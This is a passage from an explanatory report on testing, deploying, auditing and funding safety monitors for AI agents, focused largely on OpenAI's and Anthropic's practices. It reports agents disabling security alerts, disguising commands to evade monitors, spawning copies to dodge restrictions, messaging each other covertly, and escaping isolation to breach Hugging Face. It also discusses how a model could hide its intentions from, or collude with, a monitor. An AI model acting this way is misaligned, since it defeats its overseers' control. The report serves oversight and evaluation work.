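A replay keeps the user's messages fixed, but people may ask a more capable model for different things, or rephrase a request after a more cautious model refuses it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. They warn that their results do not show the method would still work when models' abilities change suddenly, such as when they gain a major new tool.

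Attackers learn nothing from a monitor in shadow mode, because it never blocks them. Once it goes live, they can change their wording until something gets through. Innocent users may also rephrase a blocked request, so one false alarm turns into several. The flag rate from a shadow deployment is therefore only a starting estimate for live use.

A monitor can also correctly flag an answer and still fail to stop it. During the attacks on Anthropic's first prototype, one report seemed to show a completely successful attack, but a software fault had let part of an answer through after the classifier flagged it. Like the fault that kept Wu's monitor from affecting quality scores, this one would not have shown up in shadow mode. Cunningham and colleagues recommend thorough end-to-end testing. A developer can do this before going live by switching on blocking in a private copy of the service and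 sending it requests that the monitor is known to flag.

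## Handing a tool over to the teams that deploy models

A monitor that has passed its shadow trial still needs people to run it every day. During the trials, its builders could restart it after a crash and knew which scores to distrust. The deployment team lacks that experience, so the developer has to settle several things before the handover.

| What to settle | Questions for the team |
|---|---|
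| Owner | Who fixes faults, approves changes and answers for missed cases? |
| Limit on delay and compute | How long may users wait, and what happens to traffic if the monitor is slow or down? |
| Reviewers | Who reads the flags, and how quickly, at night and at weekends? |
| Rule for flags | Which flags block an answer or pause an agent, and which only go to a reviewer? |
| Off switch | Who may use it, and what protects users while the monitor is off? |

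A monitor that checks each answer before the user sees it can prevent harm, but it makes the user wait. Checking afterwards avoids the wait, but an agent can keep acting until someone steps in. If the monitor checks an agent at intervals, the longest possible wait for a human response is:

time between checks + time the monitor takes + time until a reviewer starts

If a monitor checks every 30 minutes, processing takes 5 minutes and a reviewer starts within 30 minutes, an agent could act for 65 minutes before anyone looked. If that is too long, the monitor needs to be able to pause the agent automatically. Quick review is also expensive, because keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs.

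Warning signs are of little use unless someone is responsible for working out what they mean. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the company's agents had been leaving each other messages in Artifactory, a system for installing software packages, since May 2026. The agents caused an Artifactory outage in early July. Security staff investigated and locked the system down before they understood the full scale of the activity, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI later admitted that early signs could have led to a faster response, and its plan of action includes a more centralised process for handling incidents.

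The rule for flags should also cover training. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising a model whenever a monitor objects to its reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions while it goes on misbehaving. A deployment team can safely use these flags to pause a training run or start an investigation, but using them to correct the model's reasoning may make the monitor ineffective.

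The model must not be able to control the off switch or the alerts. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent had interpreted the instruction as covering monitoring notifications too.

### Limited live use

A developer can limit a tool's first live use to its own employees or to a small share of traffic. A developer that uses a share of traffic should select whole accounts instead of single messages. If a monitor covered a random 1% of messages, a user whose request it blocked could send the request again and get through 99% of the time.

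A monitor that covers only a small share of traffic produces little data. On a service with a million exchanges a day, a monitor that covers 1% of them and flags 0.05% of those will block about five a day, or 150 in a month. That is enough to see how users react and whether reviewers can cope, but far too few to measure how often the monitor misses rare attacks, so the team also needs to send planted attacks through the live system.

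Before the trial begins, the developer should decide which results will widen it and which will end it. It could use rules like these:

| What the team watches | Widen the trial if | Pause or end it if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flags | It is close to the forecast from the shadow trial | A backlog of unread flags keeps growing |
| Mistaken blocks | They are few, and staff quickly reverse them | Users come to harm because they did not get an answer |
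| Planted attacks | The system stops them | The monitor flags them but they still get through |
| Delay and cost | Both stay within the limits at the busiest hours | Either exceeds its limit and engineers cannot fix it |
| Off switch | Staff have used it successfully in a drill | It fails or takes too long |

OpenAI also points out that once a tool is deployed and blocks a model, it limits what the company can learn about how the model would have acted without it. A developer can recover part of this information by having people read a random sample of the blocked exchanges.

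OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages that a model goes through: research in sealed-off environments, use by employees, and release to customers. The company evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model must pass a safety review before moving to the next. Employees are convenient test users because they can report what a monitor missed. But they mostly do research and programming, and OpenAI warns that findings from internal use may not apply elsewhere. For example, a monitor that rarely flags programmers by mistake could still raise many false alarms when chemistry students use the model.

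### OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents

The most detailed public account of a monitor in internal use is OpenAI's, from March 2026. The monitor checks the coding agents that employees use, and it builds on the company's 2025 finding that one language model can detect another's cheating by reading its chain of thought.

The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model. It read everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning and tool use, and covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from employees' unusual or local setups. Severe cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

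OpenAI's monitor caught agents disguising commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. One agent, after receiving hundreds of automated messages asking for the time, eventually replied with text presented as instructions from a user, including a command to delete login keys. OpenAI attributed this more to confusion than to a serious attack. An agent could try the same trick on the monitor, which has to read whatever the agent writes. The researcher who presented the work agreed that this risk needs watching. OpenAI had found no real cases of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging.

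OpenAI checked the monitor by comparing its flags with the cases employees had reported on their own. The monitor had flagged all of these and found others. One reader objected that this is a low bar, because it does not show how the monitor would handle an agent trying to evade it. Employees also report what they notice, so their reports contain few well-hidden cases. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many cases they reported. If they had reported ten, a monitor that missed 26% of such cases would still have caught all ten about one time in twenty.

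The researcher replied that a model would first have to think of a way to evade the monitor, and that the monitor would probably see this planning because models at the time seemed unable to control their written reasoning. He added that testing the monitor with deliberate attacks had become a high priority. His first point was reasonable in March but is weaker now, since GPT-6 Astra can control its reasoning far better than earlier models. By October, OpenAI was running such tests, using agents that tried to evade or disable its monitors, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

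Another reader asked why a scheming model would report itself when the monitor and the agent could be the same model. The researcher agreed that the two might collude and said that OpenAI checks each agent's work several times with different monitors, including older models. This helps only if the older models can still understand what the newest ones are doing.

### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face incident

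The March monitor could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face because it was not running in the hacking evaluation where the attack began. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards there to measure the models' full abilities. It concluded in its technical report that its production safeguards would have classified the behaviour as unsafe. A developer can therefore accurately report 99.9% coverage and still leave its most dangerous work unmonitored, if that work falls outside the traffic it counts.

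OpenAI described a much larger system on 29 October. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* set out its four layers, each more expensive than the one before:

| Layer | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Probes | The model's activations | Pass on anything suspicious, plus a random 5% of the rest |
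| 1. Reviewing model | Recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools | Looks for deception, unauthorised actions and tampering with evaluations |
| 2. Investigating agents | The agent's whole history, with code they can run in isolation | One looks for cases that need intervention, another for behaviour worth studying |
| 3. Automated investigation of sensitive work | The transcript together with network records | Decides whether to alert a person |

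OpenAI uses the random 5% sample because it does not yet know how well the probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The sample also lets the company estimate how many cases the probes miss. If the reviewing model found three real cases in the sample, the probes would have missed about 60 in total. A single short incident has only a 5% chance of being included. But if the misbehaviour were spread over 45 separately sampled pieces of traffic, the chance that at least one would reach the reviewing model would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%.

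Internal coding traffic and the training runs of the most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model, which checks them whenever an agent finishes a turn or summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which matters for agents that work for hours without finishing a turn.

For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the system covers every evaluation, every reinforcement learning run and every setting where the model uses tools. It also covers most work by other models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

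According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers, and OpenAI will not charge customers for it. If it covered a third of a company's computing, the total compute bill would rise by about 7%. The figure dates from August, so the system described in October may cost more or less.

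OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded behaviour from July. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to stop them. But its engineers had studied the incident while improving the monitors, so it was not a held-out case. Diario TI also notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation of the result.

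A real case in September is better evidence because it involved a new failure and real staff responding. During training, a model used a misconfigured internet address service to reach the live internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still under way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. However, one caught case does not show how many others the monitors missed.

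OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models to strengthen their containment. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI had already stopped such training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer. A flag can therefore lead to an expensive decision, so the developer needs to decide beforehand who may make it.

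The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside testers from METR and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood in July, and that OpenAI says it has since fixed them.

### Adopting a tool in a supporting role

Some tools are useful before they are fully reliable. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text were forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. The interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

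A tool in a supporting role can prompt a closer look, but the developer does not depend on it to prevent harm. Staff confirm its findings by other means before acting on them. They never treat a lack of findings as proof that nothing is wrong, and they do not relax another safeguard because the tool is running.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders when Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked their findings by using other interpretability methods and varying the prompts. A tool that often invents details can still contribute to an audit if its findings are checked this way.

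As with alignment techniques, the developer should judge such a tool by what it adds to the safeguards already in place. A supporting monitor that catches few attacks can be worth having if the main monitor misses most of them. Its false alarms count against it, because someone has to investigate them.

A supporting tool can become the main one without anyone deciding that it should. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. If this makes monitors that read reasoning less effective, developers will depend more on monitors that read activations, even if those have not improved. A developer can guard against this by recording which safeguard it relies on for each kind of harm, and by testing a supporting tool to the higher standard before making it the main one.

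### When a tool should go back for more tests

A tool's test results apply to the model, traffic and software it was tested with. OpenAI acknowledges that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. No developer appears to have published a full set of rules for retesting, but the failures described so far suggest these:

| What has changed | Where the tool should return |
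|---|---|
| A new or retrained model | Offline tests, and a shadow trial if the error rates have moved |
| The model's standing instructions or tools | Replay or a shadow trial |
| New kinds of users, languages or much longer tasks | Offline tests on the new kind of case, then a shadow trial |
| The monitor's own model, instructions or threshold | Offline tests on held-out cases, then a shadow trial |
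| The software that carries out the monitor's decisions | End-to-end tests with planted attacks |
| A serious miss in live use | Offline tests that include the miss and variations on it |

A monitor's performance can decline for no obvious reason, so a team also needs to check it regularly. The team could send 20 planted attacks through the live system each week. A monitor that normally catches 90% of them will miss six or more in only about 1% of weeks, so six or more misses are a good reason to retest it. If its catch rate fell to 60%, this rule would trigger a retest in the first week 87% of the time. If the rate fell only to 80%, the rule would trigger a retest in about 20% of weeks, and the team would have to combine several weeks' results to detect the decline sooner.

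Live failures are the best source of new test cases, because they show what the earlier tests left out. At OpenAI, AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave. When they expose a gap in the company's tests, OpenAI confirms the finding, builds a fixed test from it, and uses that test to compare models and try out remedies. For a monitor, testers need to save the information the monitor had at the time, including the tool results, and label when it should have raised an alarm. They should also write variations of the incident and withhold some from the people who repair the monitor. Otherwise the repair may fit only the original incident, a weakness that Wu's rules also had.

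These fixed tests go out of date. OpenAI notes that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The tests can still be useful for comparing models. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reason about what testers want from them respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, but the models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use.

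In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew an internal model from use after it worked around its restrictions, and built new safeguards before continuing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the decision but argued that developers who keep patching individual failures without finding the underlying problem are "sitting on a time bomb". Updating a monitor to catch a past escape does not make the model less inclined to attempt another. Repeated failures of the same kind are therefore a reason to re-examine the alignment techniques, even if the monitor caught every one.

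Withdrawing a poor tool can be riskier than keeping it, because the model may have gained access to sensitive systems on the assumption that the tool would monitor it. The deployment team should keep the old monitor running until a replacement has passed its tests. If the team has to remove the monitor sooner, for example because it harms users or an attacker has learned to control it, the team should take away the access that depended on it, or take the model out of service as OpenAI did.

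## Who should run the tests and who should pay

A deployment team deciding whether to keep a monitor usually relies on other people's test results. Those people may have built the monitor, or may work for a company eager to release its next model. A good tester needs access to the model and its traffic, the skill to set up a fair test, enough independence to report a bad result, and enough speed to finish before the next model arrives. The ratings below are rough judgements of how four possible testers compare.

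| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | High, and staff know the model | Low | Fast |
| A private outside evaluator | Whatever the developer allows | High, but with few staff | Fairly high, depending on who chooses and pays it | Negotiations over access cause delays |
| A government institute | Whatever agreements or laws provide | High in some fields, but hiring is hard | Free of company interests, exposed to politics | Depends on how early it gets access |
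| A body shared by several developers | Whatever its members agree to give | Can borrow members' experts | Independent of each member, less so of the industry | Slow to set up, quick to reuse |

### The case for each tester

Of the four, only the developer can run a shadow trial on all its traffic without asking permission. Outsiders can replay public chats, but these are a poor guide to how agents behave. A developer can also publish more than an outsider under contract. In November 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and OpenAI studied the same question in its own labs. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), OpenAI's study had richer data because Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence from METR's.

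The main objection to developers testing their own tools is that they want the tools to pass. A developer's researchers may have spent a year on a tool, and a failure could delay a release. Even honest testers make choices that affect the result. For example, when Kramár and colleagues changed the weight of a missed attack, the ranking changed. A developer can reduce this problem by assigning the test to staff who did not build the tool and do not report to the people in charge of the release.

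An outside evaluator has no tool of its own to defend, and it may recognise a flaw it has already seen at another company. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system in one of the few published cases of outsiders directly testing a developer's safety tool. CNA reports that each organisation sent one researcher for about three weeks and that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes by late October. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, according to METR, found new vulnerabilities.

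The main weakness of outside evaluators is that they need an invitation from the developer. They are also few. Two people working for three weeks can find flaws in a monitor, but they can hardly measure its error rates on every kind of traffic.

A government institute does not sell models and can get access to those of several competing developers. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports. The agreements also covered joint work on reducing risks, which could include testing safety tools. The British institute had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with its American counterpart, so two governments could use the same set of tests. NIST, which housed the American institute, has shown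 with TrojAI that a public body can run outside developers' detectors on test cases hidden from those developers.

Those agreements were voluntary, however, and a new government can change an institute's priorities. The US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, dropping "safety" from the name. Public bodies also struggle to hire. *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) pointed out that AI companies offer experts high salaries and the most advanced technology, and that similar competition had left the US government short of cybersecurity staff.

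A shared body can spread the cost of work that every developer needs. Suppose a good set of sealed test cases costs $2 million to make and each developer needs $200,000 to run its own tools on it. Five developers working separately would spend $11 million, while five sharing one set would spend $3 million. One precedent is the association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure boilers after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865. It grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and medical devices (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*).

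Members of a shared testing body may prefer tests they can all pass. The body also cannot replace each developer's own tests, because a monitor's results on one company's model may not carry over to another's.

The most practical arrangement is to divide the work. The developer runs the trials on real traffic, and a shared body maintains the sealed cases. A government institute handles cases too dangerous to circulate, such as those about biological weapons. After the developer has submitted all its results, an outside evaluator picks some of its tests at random and repeats them.

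Repeating even a few tests can expose widespread errors. If 10 of a developer's 40 test results are wrong and the evaluator repeats 8 tests chosen at random, it has a 92% chance of picking at least one with a wrong result. If only 2 results are wrong, the chance falls to 36%. The evaluator should therefore always repeat the tests that matter most to the decision and pick the rest at random.

### What access changes

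Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The argument relies partly on Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, and the company evaluated that monitoring itself. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, but this does not replace an independent review.

In October, three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

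The researchers had read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A hypothetical case shows how examples can change a judgement when the statistics stay the same. A developer might report that its monitor caught 95 of 100 planted attacks. The monitor may be good enough for now if the five attacks it missed were cleverly disguised, but something is wrong with it if the agent openly described its plan in three of them. An outsider who sees only the 95% figure cannot tell which kind of attack the monitor missed.

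This access was still limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the report, so they could judge Anthropic's account of its monitoring but could not run the monitors. The reviewers at OpenAI could examine the system itself and find flaws that the company had not known about. Access to a safety tool is therefore more useful to reviewers than a longer report about it.

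Publication terms matter too, because a finding that stays inside the company cannot help anyone else decide whether to trust the tool. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presented the results of a separate project, for which four researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. The terms of these reviews differed greatly:

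| What METR examined | What it could see | What it could publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring system, with Redwood Research | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact without the reviewers being able to disclose it |
| Anthropic's August risk report | The internal version of the report | Its review, subject to a veto and redactions that Anthropic did not use |
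| How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic | Confidential evidence inside the company | Its main conclusions, but not most of the evidence it found most informative |
| Anthropic's risks and practices, under the October agreement | Internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |

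Giving testers more access does not always give the public more evidence. METR saw far more for its study of AI research than for its review of the risk report, but could show readers less of what it saw. Letting testers disclose redactions helps because readers then know that information is missing. In its earlier study of AI agents at four companies, METR could report that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

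### Access by invitation

All these reviews depended on the companies' consent. NDTV, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them and had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. The companies feared that findings might reveal trade secrets, but the same information can be essential to judging a risk, which has led to disputes.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. The third tier, which includes METR, adds access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. SecureBio is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

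UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors, whereas an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement. Mother Jones also judges that METR has far less independence than bank examiners are required to have.

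An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it takes no money from the company. The October review is some evidence against this worry, since METR criticised the report sharply and Anthropic did not block publication, though it could have. But a company that intended to block criticism would probably choose a different reviewer. The best protection would be a contract or law giving the evaluator a right of access that the developer cannot withdraw after a bad result.

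### AI Assurance Levels

Readers need a way to tell a review of documents from a thorough investigation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which show how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

| Level | What the audit provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best of current practice, recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
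| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted and a fuller range of systems and processes examined | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels grade audits, so a monitor cannot "pass AAL-2". They affect the testing of safety tools only indirectly, because auditors would have to verify a company's claims about its safeguards and could choose their own measures instead of the company's. If a developer claimed that its monitor caught 90% of attacks, an auditor could rerun the test with different attacks. Auditors would have much less reason to examine tools the developer had not adopted, or to check whether a rejected monitor would have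 worked better.

Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a whole system or company from a test of one component. A monitor with low error rates does little good if nobody reads its flags. A company with good procedures can also have a poor monitor, and an auditor who examines mostly procedures may not notice.

Under the proposal, each audit finding would also state the assumptions behind it and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer held, for example after a major change to the model. Developers could use the same rule to enforce the retests that safety tools need after such changes.

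Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit if audits became standard. This is a reason to support the paper's call for a separate body to check the auditors, though it does not make the proposal wrong. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the United States.

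### What developers keep to themselves

Frazier argued in 2023 that AI companies had a monopoly on the information outsiders need to judge the risks of their models. A similar argument applies to safety tools, because developers have reasons to withhold both the tools and their test results. A monitor that raises fewer false alarms makes a product more pleasant to use, so a developer may want to keep it from competitors. A failed test is embarrassing and takes time to write up. Publishing a monitor's weaknesses can also help attackers or teach future models how to evade it.

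In the OpenAI review, for example, METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. Other companies that monitor coding agents may have some of the same flaws, but they cannot use the summary to check for them.

This argument can be overstated, since Google published its comparison of probes, Anthropic published the design of its classifiers, and OpenAI released most of its monitorability tests for anyone to use. Developers can also have a good reason for secrecy. Anthropic said it made redactions from METR's November assessment to remove information that could help other developers move faster, and a safety researcher might well want to keep such information from spreading. This reason is much weaker for a monitor's error rates, which are of little use to a competitor trying to build a more powerful model.

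The more serious gap is in reports of failed tools. Developers usually publish tools that worked, so a team looking for a monitor cannot easily find out which designs others have tried and dropped. If five companies each test the same poor design for ten weeks, a shared record could have saved four of them that time. The record would need only a description of the tool, the kind of model and data, the result and the reason for stopping. An independent body could remove the company's name, which would make it less embarrassing to contribute.

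### Who pays the tester

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay an outside tester directly. Companies pay their financial auditors this way, and it works badly when the auditor cannot afford to lose the client. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing that found such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour. They add that assessors may own shares in an AI company or hope to work there later.

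Brundage and colleagues propose several protections for this model. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and people who moved between a company and an auditor would have to wait before working on that company's audits. These rules would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, so they also urgently call for other ways to pay auditors.

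Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund, which would then choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, which gives:

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million, and 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

That is about what a large American company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and assessors would rotate after a set period so that none became too close to one company. Each new assessor would have to learn how the developer's systems work before testing its safety tools, but an overlap of a few weeks with the previous assessor would reduce the time lost.

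A smaller fund already exists. The Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropic donors announced the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million, and the independent Meridian Institute initially ran it. The fund shows that competitors can pool money, but it makes research grants and does not assign testers to companies.

A government can also pay. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million to fund research on alignment and control. By February 2026, the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Public grants free researchers from depending on a single client, but here a developer supplied about a fifth of the money. The conflict of interest is smaller than in a direct contract as long as OpenAI has no say in which projects get funded. Grants also tend to fund new research, whereas retesting a monitor on every new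 model is routine work that rarely leads to a publication.

METR is funded by philanthropic donations and for this reason takes no money from AI companies, according to an employee quoted by Mother Jones. METR discloses that the companies do give it access to their models and free use of them. This support is valuable because METR runs many experiments.

Personal ties also remain. One co-author of the November assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. Under METR's updated policy, the co-author would have to withdraw from such a project. No METR employee held Anthropic shares at the time, but METR has acknowledged that some staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

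METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimates that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. One company's contribution of $9.5 million to the proposed fund would therefore pay for almost two of them. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support evaluators in the long run. Donors can also have interests of their own, such as investments in AI companies, so an evaluator should disclose its donors.

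### The crash-test precedent

Insurers could pay for tests because they lose money when safety measures fail. Frazier's model is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers founded in 1959. The institute built on academic crash research that had tested specific safety features, the equivalent of AI safety tools. That research led carmakers to adopt better door latches before any law required them to.

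Insurance associations and car insurers still fund the Institute, which has made it willing to contradict carmakers. When carmakers advertised their 1972 models as safer, the Institute tested the claim and found that the new cars cost more to repair than the old ones after the same crashes. It has also changed its frontal crash test as carmakers learned to do well on earlier versions, much as someone testing monitoring tools has to replace sealed cases.

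The precedent has limits because the monitor that a developer uses on its own agents is not for sale, unlike a car, which anyone can buy and crash. Car crashes are also common and easy to observe, so insurers can tell whether a safety feature reduces claims. A monitor against sabotage might go years without stopping a serious attack, and one catastrophe could cost more than insurers can pay. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, according to Brundage and colleagues, who want governments to decide quickly whether to allow this.

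Insurers would also care mainly about harm that leads to claims. They might pay for tests of a monitor that prevents coding agents from deleting customers' data, but take little interest in one that detects whether a model behaves differently during safety tests. Koivula and Tlaie want insurers to offer lower premiums to companies that pass credible assessments, but argue that this requires laws making developers liable for harm. In case no insurance market develops, Frazier suggests other sources of money, including a trust set up by the largest AI companies.

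For routine tests of safety tools, the common fund looks like the best of these options, because its budget grows with the industry and no developer can reward a tester for favourable results. But a company could pay its share and still refuse to give the chosen tester access, unless the fund made access a condition of membership.

### What the law requires

US state laws now require large developers to explain how they manage severe risks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the three main laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals from members of Congress.

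| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
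| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Federal evaluations, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

None of the three state laws sets a maximum error rate for monitors or names tests that an alignment technique must pass. California's SB 53 comes closest to addressing safety tools. It requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company reviews whether its safeguards are adequate and how it uses third parties to assess them. The developer must follow the framework but also writes it, so it could promise only a light review and still comply while using a monitor that misses half of all attacks.

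SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore face liability if it advertised a 5% miss rate for its monitor when its own tests showed 50%. It would face much less legal risk if it had never tested the monitor and made no claim about it, which gives developers a reason to avoid testing.

Illinois adds outside audits, but an audit can confirm that a company follows its framework without measuring how well its monitors work. The audits will do more to improve safety tools if auditors insist on seeing test results and repeat some of the tests.

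Each of the three proposals before Congress would go further, creating a regulator in the Commerce Department and allowing the government to block dangerous models. A developer facing a block would have a strong reason to show that its safeguards work, although the regulator would have to decide what evidence to accept. The SAFE AI Act would also place evaluators inside companies by law, so they would no longer depend on being invited. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and none of the three proposals is law.

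Six companies promised to hire external auditors under the White House agreement, but that agreement is not a law. According to Koivula and Tlaie, the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act specifies when developers need an independent assessment.

### Antitrust and joint testing

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrict competition, such as fixing prices or holding back products. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement at their customers' expense by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had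 said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

The suit concerns the pace of development and does not challenge joint tests of safety tools. Comparing five monitors on the same cases does not restrict what anyone can sell, and it may help all the companies offer better products. Even so, company lawyers may hesitate to approve a joint project while the suit is pending.

Some forms of cooperation are riskier than others. Testers may need to know when a new model will be ready or how much it costs to run, and competitors should not learn this from one another. If the companies jointly agreed to reject an outside firm's monitor, the firm could complain of a boycott. The riskiest step would be a promise that nobody will release a model until its monitor passes, because even with a good reason, this is an agreement to hold back products.

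An independent body can avoid most of these problems by collecting confidential information from each developer separately, publishing only results about the tools, and letting each developer decide for itself what to adopt. Partly for this reason, Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run their fund.

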